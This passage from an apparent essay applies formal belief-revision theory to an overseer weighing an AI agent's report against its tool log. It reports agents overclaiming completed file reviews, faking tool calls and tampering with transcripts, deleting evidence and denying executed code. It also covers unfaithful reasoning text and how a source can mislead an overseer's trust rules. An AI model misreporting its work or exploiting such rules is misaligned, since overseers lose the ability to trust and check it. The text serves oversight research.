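The exclamation mark stands for consolidation, which means removing enough sentences to make a base consistent. Suppose the base is {*l*, *l → ¬a*} and the report adds *a*. Dropping *a* means rejecting the report, dropping *l* means treating the log as corrupted, and dropping *l → ¬a* means treating the log as incomplete. Consolidation gives the new sentence no advantage over the old ones, so the overseer needs a way to compare them.

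In David Makinson's **screened revision**, the overseer chooses in advance some core beliefs that no input can remove. If *p* is consistent with the core, the overseer revises by *p* and keeps the core intact. Otherwise, the overseer's beliefs stay the same. An overseer whose core contains both *l* and *l → ¬a* will always reject the claim to have read all twelve files. If the core contains only *l*, the overseer accepts the claim and gives up *l → ¬a*, the assumption that the log is complete.

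A core belief should therefore be one the overseer would be right never to question. "The log contains nine reads" is a fairly good candidate, since anyone can recount the entries. Subagents may have separate records, so "Anything missing from the log did not happen" is a poor candidate.

**Credibility-limited revision** uses a set *C* of credible sentences. If *p* is in *C*, the overseer revises by *p* as usual; otherwise *K* stays the same. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) uses the term "relative success" for the guarantee that the overseer either accepts the input or keeps the prior beliefs. The paper also shows that no such operation exists in a framework that permits inconsistent beliefs. An overseer using this method therefore has to judge the report's credibility before accepting a contradiction.

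Outright rejection can be too strong. A doubtful report may not justify believing that the agent read all twelve files, but it may be a reason to stop being sure that it didn't. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study an operation that allows for this, with a set *C*<sub>H</sub> of highly credible sentences and a set *C*<sub>L</sub> of less credible ones:

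- If *p* is in *C*<sub>H</sub>, the result is *K* ∗ *p*.
- If *p* is in *C*<sub>L</sub>, the result is (*K* ∗ *p*) ∩ *K*.
- If *p* is in neither set, the result is *K*.

The intersection in the middle case contains only the old beliefs that would survive accepting *p*, so it is the same as contracting by *¬p*. An overseer who believed *¬a* because of the log and gave the report this intermediate standing would stop believing *¬a* without coming to believe *a*. That matches Jarmak's advice to mark a doubtful action "unknown" until someone has checked it.

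### When an explanation makes a claim credible

An agent might make an unbelievable claim believable by adding detail to it. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of hearing that your five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. You would probably dismiss the claim, but accept it after learning that the King had visited a local school that day. Similarly, an overseer might reject "I read all twelve files" but accept "I read all twelve files, three of them through a subagent".

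A common condition rules this out by requiring that everything that follows from a credible sentence also be credible. The longer report implies the shorter one, so an overseer who finds the longer one credible would have to accept the shorter one too. Booth and Varzinczak drop the condition. They give each possible situation a lower and an upper rank, and allow the lower rank to exceed the upper one. On learning *p*, the overseer looks at the situations in which *p* is true and keeps those whose lower rank is no greater than the smallest upper rank among them. If none qualifies, the overseer rejects *p*.

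The ranks in this example are assumed:

| Situation | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not read all twelve files | 0 | 1 |
| It read all twelve without subagents | 3 | 1 |
| It read all twelve, some through subagents | 2 | 2 |

Before the report, the smallest upper rank is 1, so only the situation in the top row qualifies and the overseer believes *¬a*. The bare claim *a* leaves the other two situations, whose lower ranks are 3 and 2. The smallest upper rank is still 1, so neither qualifies and the overseer rejects the claim. The fuller claim leaves only the situation with subagents, whose lower rank of 2 does not exceed its upper rank of 2, so the overseer accepts this claim.

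The method fits how people respond to explanations, but it also gives an agent a way to overcome the overseer's doubts with a false explanation, because the agent can describe an invented subagent as easily as a real one. The overseer should treat the explanation as a reason to look for the subagent's record.

### Claims that nothing contradicts

Most of these operations protect only an overseer who already has a reason to disbelieve the report. In semi-revision and screened revision, the overseer accepts any input that is compatible with their existing beliefs. Credibility-limited revision can be stricter in principle, but the conditions on credibility in Garapa and colleagues' main theorem imply that a claim can fall short of the higher level of credibility only if the overseer already believes its negation (a consequence derived here). An overseer who has not opened the log has no belief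 that the agent skipped files, so they would accept the report in full.

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, reject the idea that information from an untrusted source should be accepted merely because it is consistent with what one already believes. They instead assess how far the source can be trusted before revising any beliefs.

### Accepting only what the source can tell

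The operations so far treat a report as one sentence. Suppose the agent writes "I read all twelve files and found two defects". An overseer who finds the whole sentence incredible because of the claim about coverage also loses the information about the defects. **Selective revision** avoids this by passing the report through a function *f* before revising:

*K* ∘ *p* = *K* ∗ *f*(*p*)

Usually *f*(*p*) is a consequence of *p*, so the overseer accepts part of the report and adds nothing to it. Here, *f*(*p*) could be "the agent found two defects". The formula does not specify where *f* comes from.

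In Booth and Hunter's approach, the overseer accepts only the parts of a report that rest on distinctions the overseer trusts the source to draw. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to tell sickness from health, but not diamonds from imitations, so she should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel, even if the doctor is sincere about both.

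To apply the idea to the agent, let *d* be "the two defects the agent describes are really in the files". There are four possible states, depending on whether *a* and *d* are true. An overseer who trusts the agent on defects but not on coverage sorts them into two groups, or cells:

{*a* ∧ *d*, *¬a* ∧ *d*} | {*a* ∧ *¬d*, *¬a* ∧ *¬d*}

The overseer trusts the agent to identify the right cell, but not to tell apart the states inside it. Such a division of the states is a trust partition, written Π, and Π(*s*) is the cell that contains state *s*. For a report *p*, the overseer collects every cell that contains a state in which *p* is true:

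Π[*p*] = ⋃ {Π(*s*) : *p* is true in *s*}

The new beliefs are whatever is true in all the most plausible states of Π[*p*], judged by the overseer's existing beliefs.

The agent's report is *a* ∧ *d*, which is true in only one state. That state's cell also contains *¬a* ∧ *d*, so the overseer treats the report as evidence for both states. If the overseer has already read the log and believes *¬a*, then *¬a* ∧ *d* is more plausible, and the overseer concludes that the defects are real and that the agent did not read every file. If the overseer has not read the log and has no opinion about *a*, both states remain possible, so the overseer believes *d* and leaves *a* open.

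This makes the order of reading irrelevant in the example. An overseer who reads the report first believes only *d*, and can later add *¬a* from the log without giving up a belief. Reading the log first leads to the same two beliefs. The two sources no longer conflict because the overseer trusts them on different questions.

If the partition puts all states in one cell, the overseer trusts the source on nothing and never changes beliefs in response to it. If every state has its own cell, the overseer trusts the source completely, and the method becomes ordinary AGM revision. A partition can also express trust on a point that the report doesn't state separately. Suppose an overseer trusts the agent to know whether it read any files, but not how many. The states with one to twelve reads then form a single cell. If the agent claims to have read twelve files, the overseer accepts only that it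 read at least one.

### Trust in what the agent did not find

The result for *d* depends on what "found two defects" means. If it means that two particular defects exist, the overseer can often check by opening two files. If it means that the twelve files contain only two defects, the claim also covers files the agent may not have opened. An overseer who distrusts the agent on coverage shouldn't accept that claim. The partition is useful only if it separates these meanings.

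Booth and Hunter's model also requires an overseer who takes a source at its word on a sentence to take it at its word on the negation, because both depend on the same distinction. This suits file reviews poorly, because an agent that reports a defect can point to the faulty line, while an agent that reports none may have missed one. Smyth and colleagues found agents that received faulty text and reported it as sound. An overseer might reasonably accept "this file has a defect" and doubt "this file has none", but no trust partition lets the overseer take every report of a defect at face value while discounting reports of none.

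### How a source can gain by misleading the overseer

A source that knows which matters the overseer trusts it on can sometimes exploit that trust. Booth and Hunter show this with a lamp that takes two batteries. It is bright if both work, dim if one does and dark if neither does. One battery belongs to the lamp's owner, who believes that battery works, and the other belongs to a rival. The rival tests the lamp in private, so the owner trusts the rival to know how many batteries work, but not which ones.

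If the rival reports "my battery works", the owner should not be convinced, because the rival may have seen a dim light and assumed the working battery was theirs. But if the rival reports "both batteries work", the owner accepts it, because two working batteries produce a bright light, which the rival would have recognized. A rival who wants the owner to believe that the rival's battery works therefore does better to report that both work, even if the light was dim.

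An overseer would be safe from this if the following condition held, where *p* is what the source wants the overseer to believe:

If *K* ∘ *p* does not imply *p*, then *K* ∘ *q* does not imply *p* for any consistent *q*.

Booth and Hunter prove that trust-sensitive revision does not in general satisfy the condition that, if stating *p* openly fails to convince the overseer of *p*, no other report will. It does satisfy the weaker condition that a source which cannot convince the overseer by stating *p* also cannot do so with the vaguer claim "*p* or *q*". To get *p* accepted, the source has to say something more specific or something different.

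The twelve-file example can fail in the same way. Suppose the overseer initially thinks that the agent probably skipped some files and has no real defects to report, but regards real defects as a sign of a complete reading. The states, from most to least plausible, are *¬a* ∧ *¬d*, then *a* ∧ *d*, then the remaining two. As before, the overseer trusts the agent only on *d*.

If the agent reports *a*, the claim is true in one state of each cell, so Π[*a*] contains all four states. The most plausible is still *¬a* ∧ *¬d*, so the overseer's beliefs do not change. If the agent reports *d*, Π[*d*] contains *a* ∧ *d* and *¬a* ∧ *d*. The first is more plausible, so the overseer now believes that the agent read all twelve files. The report has changed the overseer's belief about coverage, even though it did not mention coverage and the agent is not trusted on it.

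The weak point is the overseer's assumption that an agent that reports real defects has probably read everything. OverclaimBench provides evidence against this assumption, because the runs that falsely claimed a complete review still found 517 of 1,237 planted defects (calculated here from the number missed). An overseer who drops the assumption, or reads the log first, won't be misled in this way.

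Booth and Hunter consider the result neither surprising nor undesirable, because if we trust a source to draw a distinction, we also accept what follows from it. Their view is reasonable for a doctor who oversteps her expertise, but less reassuring when the source might make a false statement within its expertise, as the rival does by reporting a bright light.

*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the model, separates trust in a source's expertise from trust in its honesty. Hunter writes that if the overseer suspects dishonesty, there is little reason to believe any part of the message. The overseer's decision to accept the reported defects but reject the coverage claim therefore assumes that the agent lost track of what it had read. If the agent might have been lying, the overseer should check the two files directly.

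### Where the verdict on credibility comes from

The main objection to all these methods is that they need a judgment about credibility before they can start. Screened revision requires a core, credibility-limited revision a set *C*, selective revision a function *f*, and trust-sensitive revision a partition. Whoever chooses these has largely decided whether to believe the report. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) points out that earlier work on rejecting inputs and on trust assumes that the reliability of sources is known in advance. Hunter says that his model does not cover how trust develops.

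Grading the sources by degree of trust does not remove the problem, because the overseer must already have decided which source to trust more. Hunter gives each source a distance between two states, and a larger distance means the overseer trusts that source more to tell them apart. When trusted sources conflict, the overseer ignores distinctions whose distance is at or below a threshold, and raises the threshold one step at a time until the reports are compatible. Suppose the distance between *a* and *¬a* is 1 for the report and 2 for the log. At threshold 0, the overseer trusts both sources on coverage and they conflict. At threshold 1, the overseer relies only on the log to distinguish *a* from *¬a*, and so believes *¬a*. If the numbers were reversed, the overseer would believe *a*.

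The objection is correct, but the methods are still useful because they show what a judgment about credibility commits the overseer to. An overseer who adopts the rule "believe the agent about defects but not about coverage" can use them to work out consequences that are hard to see in the rule itself. The rule discards nothing useful from the example report, it requires trusting denials as much as discoveries, and the agent might exploit it.

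The methods also let an overseer settle the question before seeing a particular report. This is a safeguard, because an overseer who chooses the partition after reading both messages can choose one that gives the answer they wanted. Evidence about similar agents can guide the choice. For example, the OverclaimBench figure of at least 53% for false claims of a complete review is a good reason to distrust such claims in long file reviews, but not in short ones.

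A partition cannot express how strong that evidence is. The overseer either trusts the agent to draw a distinction or does not, whether false claims make up 53% of the total or 5%. The partition also stays fixed unless the overseer changes it, and the model has no rule for changing it when reports turn out to be true or false. *Who's the Expert?* proposes revising trust and belief together, so that a source's record can change how much of its past and future testimony the overseer accepts. That approach assumes that false reports come only from sources overstepping their expertise, so it does not cover an agent that knows it skipped three files.

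## Which belief gives way: ordering logs, reports and assumptions by entrenchment

Once an overseer accepts that the agent reported twelve reads and that the log shows nine, the basic AGM postulates allow them to believe either account or neither. In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed settling such choices by **entrenchment**, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly a person gives them up. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott explains that *q* is more entrenched than *p* if someone who learns that *p* and *q* are not both true keeps *q* and drops *p*. Here the overseer has to compare how entrenched *r → a* is, the assumption that the report is true, with how entrenched *l → ¬a* is, the assumption that a read missing from the log did not happen.

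### Gärdenfors's five postulates

Let *p* ≤ *q* mean that *p* is at most as entrenched as *q*, and *p* < *q* mean that *p* is less entrenched than *q*. Gärdenfors proposed five conditions on the ordering.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *t*, then *p* ≤ *t* | Comparisons carry over from one pair to the next |
| Dominance | If *p* implies *q*, then *p* ≤ *q* | A belief is never more entrenched than its consequences |
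| Conjunctiveness | *p* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) or *q* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) | "Both *p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of the two |
| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, then *p* ∉ *K* exactly when *p* ≤ *q* for all *q* | Sentences the overseer does not believe are at the bottom |
| Maximality | If *q* ≤ *p* for all *q*, then *p* is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top |

Dominance reflects the fact that an overseer who gives up a claim must also give up any claim that implies it. For example, "the agent read all twelve files" implies "the agent read file 12", so dropping the claim about file 12 means dropping the claim about all twelve, but the overseer can drop the larger claim and keep the smaller one. Together with Conjunctiveness, Dominance makes "both *p* and *q*" exactly as entrenched as whichever part the overseer would give up more readily.

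Transitivity, Dominance and Conjunctiveness also imply that the overseer can compare any two sentences. This is demanding, since "the log is complete" and "the second defect is real" have little to do with each other, but the ordering allows ties.

### From an ordering to a revision

When an overseer gives up *p*, which other beliefs survive? The rule for **entrenchment-based contraction** is that a belief *q* survives if

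*p* < (*p* ∨ *q*)

If *p* is a logical truth, the overseer cannot give it up and nothing changes. The rule uses "*p* or *q*" because it is equivalent to "if not *p*, then *q*". The rule therefore keeps *q* when the overseer would still believe it even supposing that *p* is false. For example, if the overseer gives up *a*, the belief that the agent read all twelve files, they still believe in a defect they confirmed by opening the file, because that belief would stand whether or not the agent read everything. But if they believed that the agent read file 12 only because it supposedly read all twelve, they lose that belief along with *a*.

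Revision then follows from the Levi identity: give up *¬p*, then add *p*. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, states the result as a single formula:

*K* ∗ *p* = Cn({*q* : *¬p* < *q*} ∪ {*p*})

In words, the overseer finds how entrenched *¬p* is, keeps only what is more entrenched than that, adds *p* and draws the consequences.

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that, under this formula, every ordering that meets the five conditions produces a revision that satisfies eight AGM postulates, the six basic ones and two about conjunctions. They also proved that every revision that satisfies all eight comes from some such ordering. The last two postulates require that, if *q* is compatible with what the overseer believes after learning *p*, learning *p* and *q* at once has the same result as learning *p* and then adding *q* without removing any beliefs.

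The theorem is about consistency of method and gives no basis for choosing a good ordering over a bad one. An overseer who always believes the report over the record can satisfy all eight postulates.

### The twelve files, with ranks

Numbers make the procedure easier to follow. All the ranks here are assumed, and a higher rank means that the overseer gives up the belief more reluctantly. Before opening the log, the overseer has this belief base:

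- *r*, the agent reported reading all twelve files: rank 4
- *l → ¬a*, if the log shows only nine reads, the agent did not read all twelve: rank 3
- *r → a*, if the agent reported it, the agent did it: rank 2

Any other sentence takes the rank of the weakest premise in its best proof. For example, *a* follows from *r* and *r → a*, so its rank is 2. The philosopher John Pollock defends a similar "weakest link principle" for the strength of arguments. Sentences with no proof from the base have rank 0, and logical truths rank above all other sentences because they need no premises. These ranks satisfy all five of Gärdenfors's conditions.

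Now the overseer opens the log and learns *l*, that it shows nine reads only.

1. The base implies *¬l*. From *r* and *r → a* it follows that the agent read all twelve, and *l → ¬a* then rules out a log with only nine reads.
2. This proof needs all three premises. The weakest has rank 2, so *¬l* has rank 2.
3. The overseer discards everything ranked 2 or lower, including *r → a*, *a* and *¬l*. The sentences *r* and *l → ¬a* remain.
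4. The overseer adds *l*. With *l → ¬a*, it implies *¬a*: the agent did not read all twelve files.
5. Since *r* is true and *a* is false, *r → a* is false. The diagnosis is a false report.

The contraction rule gives the same result. It keeps *r → a* only if "*¬l* or (*r → a*)" has a rank above 2, but the best proofs of that sentence have rank 2, so the rule drops *r → a*. The corresponding sentence for *l → ¬a* has rank 3, so the rule keeps that assumption.

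Changing the two lower ranks changes the verdict.

| Rank of *r → a* | Rank of *l → ¬a* | What remains before adding *l* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | *r* and *l → ¬a* | The agent did not read all twelve; the report is false |
| 3 | 2 | *r* and *r → a* | The agent read all twelve; the log is incomplete |
| 2 | 2 | *r* | The overseer suspends judgment |

Only the order of the ranks matters. Replacing 3 with 300 in the top row would change nothing.

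Because *r* ranks high, the overseer does not instead conclude that the agent never claimed to have read twelve files.

In this example, the overseer cannot conclude that the log is corrupted, because the overseer learns *l* and Success guarantees that *l* is accepted. To allow for corruption, the overseer can instead learn a weaker claim, *v*, which says that the file on the screen shows nine reads. The base then needs another assumption, *v → l*, which says that the screen matches what the software recorded. If *v → l* has rank 1, it is the weakest premise, so the overseer gives it up and keeps the other three. The overseer then concludes that the agent read all twelve and that the file on the screen is missing entries.

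### When the less entrenched belief survives

Researchers often summarize the theory by saying that the least entrenched of the conflicting beliefs gives way. Rott quotes five such statements, three of them by Gärdenfors alone or with a co-author, and proves that the summary is wrong as it stands. A standard AGM revision can remove the more entrenched of two conflicting beliefs and keep the less entrenched one.

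This can happen with the twelve files. Let *m* be "a subagent's record shows it reading the other three files", and give the assumption *m → a* rank 4. (For simplicity, *m → a* assumes that the nine reads in the main log happened.) The other ranks are unchanged, with *l → ¬a* at 3 and *r → a* at 2. The overseer now learns *l* and *m* together, and they conflict with the base in two ways. The first conflict is through the report, as before. The second is through *m → a* and *l → ¬a*, which cannot both hold if *l* and *m* are true. The weakest premise in the second conflict has rank 3, so the overseer discards everything ranked 3 or lower and keeps only *r* and *m → a*.

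Adding *m* then gives *a*, meaning that the agent did read all twelve. So *r → a* is true and returns to the overseer's beliefs, although it had the lowest rank, and the better-entrenched *l → ¬a* is false. This result is right because the subagent's record confirms the report. An overseer who deleted the lowest-ranked belief and stopped there would not reach it.

A drawback of the revision formula is that it can remove beliefs that had no part in the conflict. Suppose the base also contains *d*, "the two defects the agent described are real", at rank 1. When the overseer learns *l*, the formula removes everything at rank 2 or below unless something more entrenched supports it, so it removes *d* as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM postulates do not prevent the loss of beliefs unrelated to the input.

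**Kernel contraction**, which works on belief bases, avoids this loss. The overseer finds each minimal set of base beliefs that implies *¬l* and removes at least one member from each. Here the only such set contains *r*, *r → a* and *l → ¬a*. The overseer removes *r → a* and keeps *d*.

An entrenchment ordering also works for only one revision. Huber's example is Sophia, who believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny and that forecasts are always reliable. She hears a forecast of rain for both days and gives up her least entrenched belief, that Wednesday will be sunny. Tuesday then turns out sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are fallible. The first revision changed her beliefs but produced no new ordering, so the theory gives her no way to choose between these explanations. An overseer who finds the subagent's record a day after reading the log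 has the same problem. One remedy is to keep the original base and ranks, and redo the revision from them using everything learned so far.

### Informational value or resistance to error

The postulates constrain the ordering but don't explain why one belief should rank above another. According to the Encyclopedia, Gärdenfors holds that people should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. A scientist who gets one odd reading from an instrument should usually doubt the reading rather than the law of nature it contradicts, because the law explains far more.

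This advice is sensible for theories but works badly for an overseer. Assuming that an agent's reports are true supports many conclusions about its actions, results and reasons, including about work that no log recorded, while assuming that the log is complete supports conclusions only about tool calls. An overseer who ranked assumptions by how much they would explain if true might therefore side with the report, and an agent could improve its standing by claiming more.

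Informational value also cannot simply mean the amount of information in a sentence, because that would conflict with Dominance. "The agent read all twelve files and found two defects" contains more information than "the agent read all twelve files", but Dominance forbids ranking it higher.

A defender of Gärdenfors could reply that the log has explanatory power too, because the scaffold's code writes an entry for every call, and this mechanism explains thousands of entries across many runs. That is a good reason to trust logs, but it is good because engineers can inspect and test the mechanism. Explanatory power and reliability often go together in science, where scientists have tested the most powerful laws most heavily. But when a source can write anything, its account can explain a lot and still be unreliable.

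An overseer should instead rank a linking assumption by its resistance to error and to influence by the agent. Both matter because a record could be accurate in a thousand ordinary runs and wrong in the one where the agent alters it. Fermé and Rott (2004) study "revision by comparison", a formal method that can accommodate this approach, in which an input has the form "accept *q* at least as firmly as *p*". In Huber's version of the weather story, Sophia sees the sun on Tuesday and accepts what she sees at least as firmly as she trusts the forecast. An overseer could likewise accept what a log shows about reads at least as firmly as what the agent wrote.

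Reliability doesn't fit the postulates perfectly either. Suppose an overseer has separate evidence that an agent read each of 100 files, and gives each of those 100 beliefs the same rank. Conjunctiveness then gives "the agent read all 100 files" that rank too. But if each read independently has a 99% chance of having happened, the chance that all 100 happened is only about 37%. An ordering can't represent how small doubts like these accumulate over a long review, though it can still rank one assumption as safer than another.

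The same record can also be reliable on one question and unreliable on another, so the overseer should rank particular linking assumptions rather than whole records.

### The tool log

If a log entry shows that the agent received the contents of file 12, the belief that it received them is wrong only if the entry is false. But if there is no entry, the belief that the agent never read the file is wrong if the log omitted the read, which can happen without tampering.

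How often agents use subagents depends on the model. When the prompt neither required nor forbade subagents, Smyth and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs, Fable 5 in 44, and each of the two GLM models in 74. Claude Opus 5, the GPT models and Gemini never used them. An overseer who has only the main log can therefore rank *l → ¬a* well above *r → a* for an agent running Opus 5 under similar conditions. For Sonnet 5, it makes more sense to rank the two assumptions equally, suspend judgment and get the subagents' records.

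An agent can influence logs, though less easily than reports. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that faked tool calls expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them. An overseer should rank a log entry lower when the agent had access to the system that stores it, or when the agent's transcript is the only copy.

Even a complete, unaltered log may record the command that the agent ran without showing what the command did.

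### The final state of the files

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) created a situation where this gap mattered. Python programs import ready-made pieces of code called modules. In module shadowing, a local file runs in place of a trusted module with the same name. This can happen because Python may search the working folder before its own library.

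The researchers gave agents a routine data-processing task in a folder that contained such a file. When imported, the file wrote a marker to disk and then passed on all the functions of the genuine module, so the agent's task still worked. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that was created, changed, deleted or renamed. In the "direct" condition, the planted file replaced a module that programmers usually import themselves. In the "indirect" condition, it replaced one that other libraries import behind the scenes. Fifteen models attempted each condition three times, for 90 trials in total.

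The planted code ran in 62 trials: 23 of 45 in the direct condition and 39 of 45 in the indirect one. Agents themselves wrote an import of the module in only 8 of the 45 indirect trials. In most of the others, someone reading the commands would have seen an ordinary use of a library.

The final files did not always show whether the planted code had run. In 6 of the 62 trials the agent had deleted the marker by the end, and in 4 it had overwritten it. GPT-5.6-luna did both, in separate trials, once replacing the marker with its summary of the task. In one trial the planted code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been, which made it look as if the code had run.

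The final reports were much worse. Only 13 of the 62 mentioned the security problem, and three of those denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. The original marker was still in place in 52 trials, but only 10 reports mentioned the problem without denying the execution (calculated here).

The deletions show that an agent can erase evidence from its workspace while doing its job. The agents may not have been hiding anything, since removing stray files is normal tidying. The rates may not carry over to other settings, because the study used one simple scaffold, an isolated environment and a harmless payload.

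The final state of the twelve files can't show whether the agent read them, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. The final state is more useful for checking claims about results. If an agent reports that it wrote a function or that the tests pass, the overseer can open the file or rerun the tests. If the function is there, the belief that something created it deserves a high rank, but the belief that an event didn't happen because it left no trace deserves a low rank unless a separate record covers the time in between.

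### The agent's reasoning text

In the module-shadowing study, the agents' reasoning text was more informative than their reports. In that text, the agents expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 trials in which the code ran, and correctly identified the shadowing in 28. An overseer who read all of the text would have learned of a possible problem about three and a half times as often as one who read only the reports (calculated here).

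However, what the agents wrote did not reliably predict what they would do. A Qwen 3.8 Max agent wrote that it should not run the planted file, then used a library that loaded it. In 28 trials, the agent showed some concern without identifying the mechanism, and in 27 of them the code then ran. GPT-6 Astra voiced no concern in any of its six trials, but the code never ran because the agent always started Python outside the folder. An overseer who ranked the agents by how much concern they expressed would have put GPT-6 Astra near the bottom, even though it was the safest.

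Overseers often have little reasoning text to read. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained separately recorded thinking. The median length of those passages was 40 characters, which suggests they were summaries. Stated plans were more common, but agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. A plan such as "I will now read the remaining three files" is therefore weak evidence that the agent read them.

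A model's reasoning text may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even when the text is long and detailed. Researchers call the text **faithful** when it reflects what drove the answer. To test this, they usually add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the text mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

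Other failures appear without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which models answered "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. In its own tests, the reasoning text sometimes omitted important parts of a decision, and sometimes a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models sometimes make a mistake in a written step and later proceed as if they had corrected it, without mentioning the correction, so an error in the reasoning text does not prove an error in the work.

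A model can also give a responsible-sounding reason for being unfaithful to its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested older models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. A Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its reasoning texts. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and departed from the document without comment. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. When a model explicitly reasoned that it should follow the source, it nearly always did.

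*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes two 2025 studies that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it out to complete the task. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An overseer might therefore give more weight to the written reasoning in a difficult proof than to an agent's commentary on opening files, since the agent can open files without writing anything down.

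A correct answer doesn't show that the model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. But unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

These experiments examined what causes a model's answers, but the overseer of the twelve files wants to know what the agent did. A model that hides a hint's influence might still describe its file reads accurately, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often reasoning text misstates actions. It is safest to rely on the text only for admissions. If an agent writes "I have only opened nine of these" and later reports twelve, the admission deserves a fairly high rank. If the text never mentions skipping a file, the overseer can infer almost nothing from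 that.

### An automated checker's verdict

Suppose a checking program compares the agent's report with the log and finds that the log supports it. To conclude that the agent did the work, the overseer must assume that the program read the log correctly and that the log is accurate. By the weakest-premise rule, the conclusion can be no more entrenched than either assumption, so the program can save the overseer time but can't make up for an unreliable log.

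It can easily be worse, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check of 99 claims illustrates. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims that fixed rules could not match with log entries, and they did their hand coding without seeing its verdicts.

| Checker's verdict | Hand coding: supported | Hand coding: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 37 | 66 |
| Unsupported | 7 | 26 | 33 |

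The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, the hand coding rejected the claim "Pushed changes to remote". That session's log contained file reads, edits and status checks, but no push.

The checker's rejections were more reliable than its approvals. Hand coding matched 26 of 33 rejections (79%) and 29 of 66 approvals (44%). An overseer using this checker should rank the belief that the log does not support rejected claims well above the belief that it supports approved ones.

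These percentages differ from the checker's error rates, such as the share of all unsupported claims that it approves. In the sample, it approved 37 of 63 unsupported claims, or 59%, but the researchers selected claims by the checker's verdicts, which partly determined that share. If the two agreement percentages hold generally, a checker that approved half of all the claims it saw would approve about 42% of the unsupported ones, and one that approved nine tenths would approve about 86% of them. Both overall approval rates are assumed, and the resulting figures are calculated here.

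In an earlier attempt at the hand coding, the researchers allowed "partial" as a third answer and used it for 77% of the claims. Many claims were evidently neither plainly supported nor plainly unsupported, and the forced choice between two answers hides this. The checker was a small model from 2025, and a current one might do better.

But a new checker also needs to be tested. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to find cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. When a checker reports no problems, an overseer should likewise consider that it may have missed some.

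### Should any record be beyond revision?

Maximality gives the top rank only to logical truths, so under Gärdenfors's conditions every belief about a record is open to revision. Some theorists think this is unrealistic, because people have factual beliefs that nothing would make them abandon. **Shielded contraction** allows for such beliefs. The overseer specifies which sentences can be retracted, and any attempt to give up another belief leaves everything unchanged. Screened revision uses a protected core in a similar way when beliefs are revised to fit new information.

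An overseer might shield *l → ¬a* from revision because an agent can be persuasive. An overseer who can be persuaded to disregard the log may lose its protection when it matters most, and an automated monitor may have no good way to judge an excuse. A fixed rule of trusting the log over the agent's report is simple to apply and hard to argue with.

But suppose again that a subagent read the other three files, so the agent's report of twelve is true. An overseer with *l → ¬a* shielded sees nine reads and concludes that the report is false. Someone then produces the subagent's record. The overseer cannot give up *l → ¬a*, so to remain consistent they must reject *m → a* and conclude that the subagent's record is wrong. Because of the shield, the overseer has to dismiss one log to protect another, although the same kind of software wrote both.

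In one OverclaimBench run, Fable 5 reported that seven parallel readers had covered all 519 planning documents, and the combined records confirmed it. An overseer who treated the main log as beyond question would have wrongly recorded a large overclaim.

A high rank protects against persuasion equally well, without this drawback. If *l → ¬a* has rank 3 and the assumption that the agent's statements are true has rank 2, nothing the agent says can overturn the log. Repetition doesn't help, because a proof that relies on the agent's word has rank 2 however many statements it includes. An unsupported story about a subagent also has rank 2, but the subagent's own record has rank 4 and can overturn *l → ¬a*, as it should.

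Protecting a belief from revision adds little even when the belief is a simple count of the log's entries, since an overseer who doubts the count can repeat it. The belief that most needs to stay open to revision is that an event did not happen if the log has no entry for it. An overseer who treats that belief as certain has no reason to look for a missing record.

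## Reasoning with the contradiction unresolved: paraconsistent logic

An overseer who ranks the report and the log equally has to suspend judgment until further evidence arrives, such as a subagent's record. The overseer may have to make other decisions before then. For example, the developer may need to know today whether the two reported defects are real. Keeping both *a* and *¬a* in the meantime preserves the fact that the records disagree. Deleting both would leave the overseer with the same beliefs about coverage as someone who never opened the log.

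Testa (2015), in *The Cost of Consistency*, makes a general case for tolerating contradictions. Under the AGM theory, a reasoner should stay consistent and lose as little information as possible. Testa argues that these aims conflict, because removing beliefs to restore consistency loses information and because a contradiction is itself informative.

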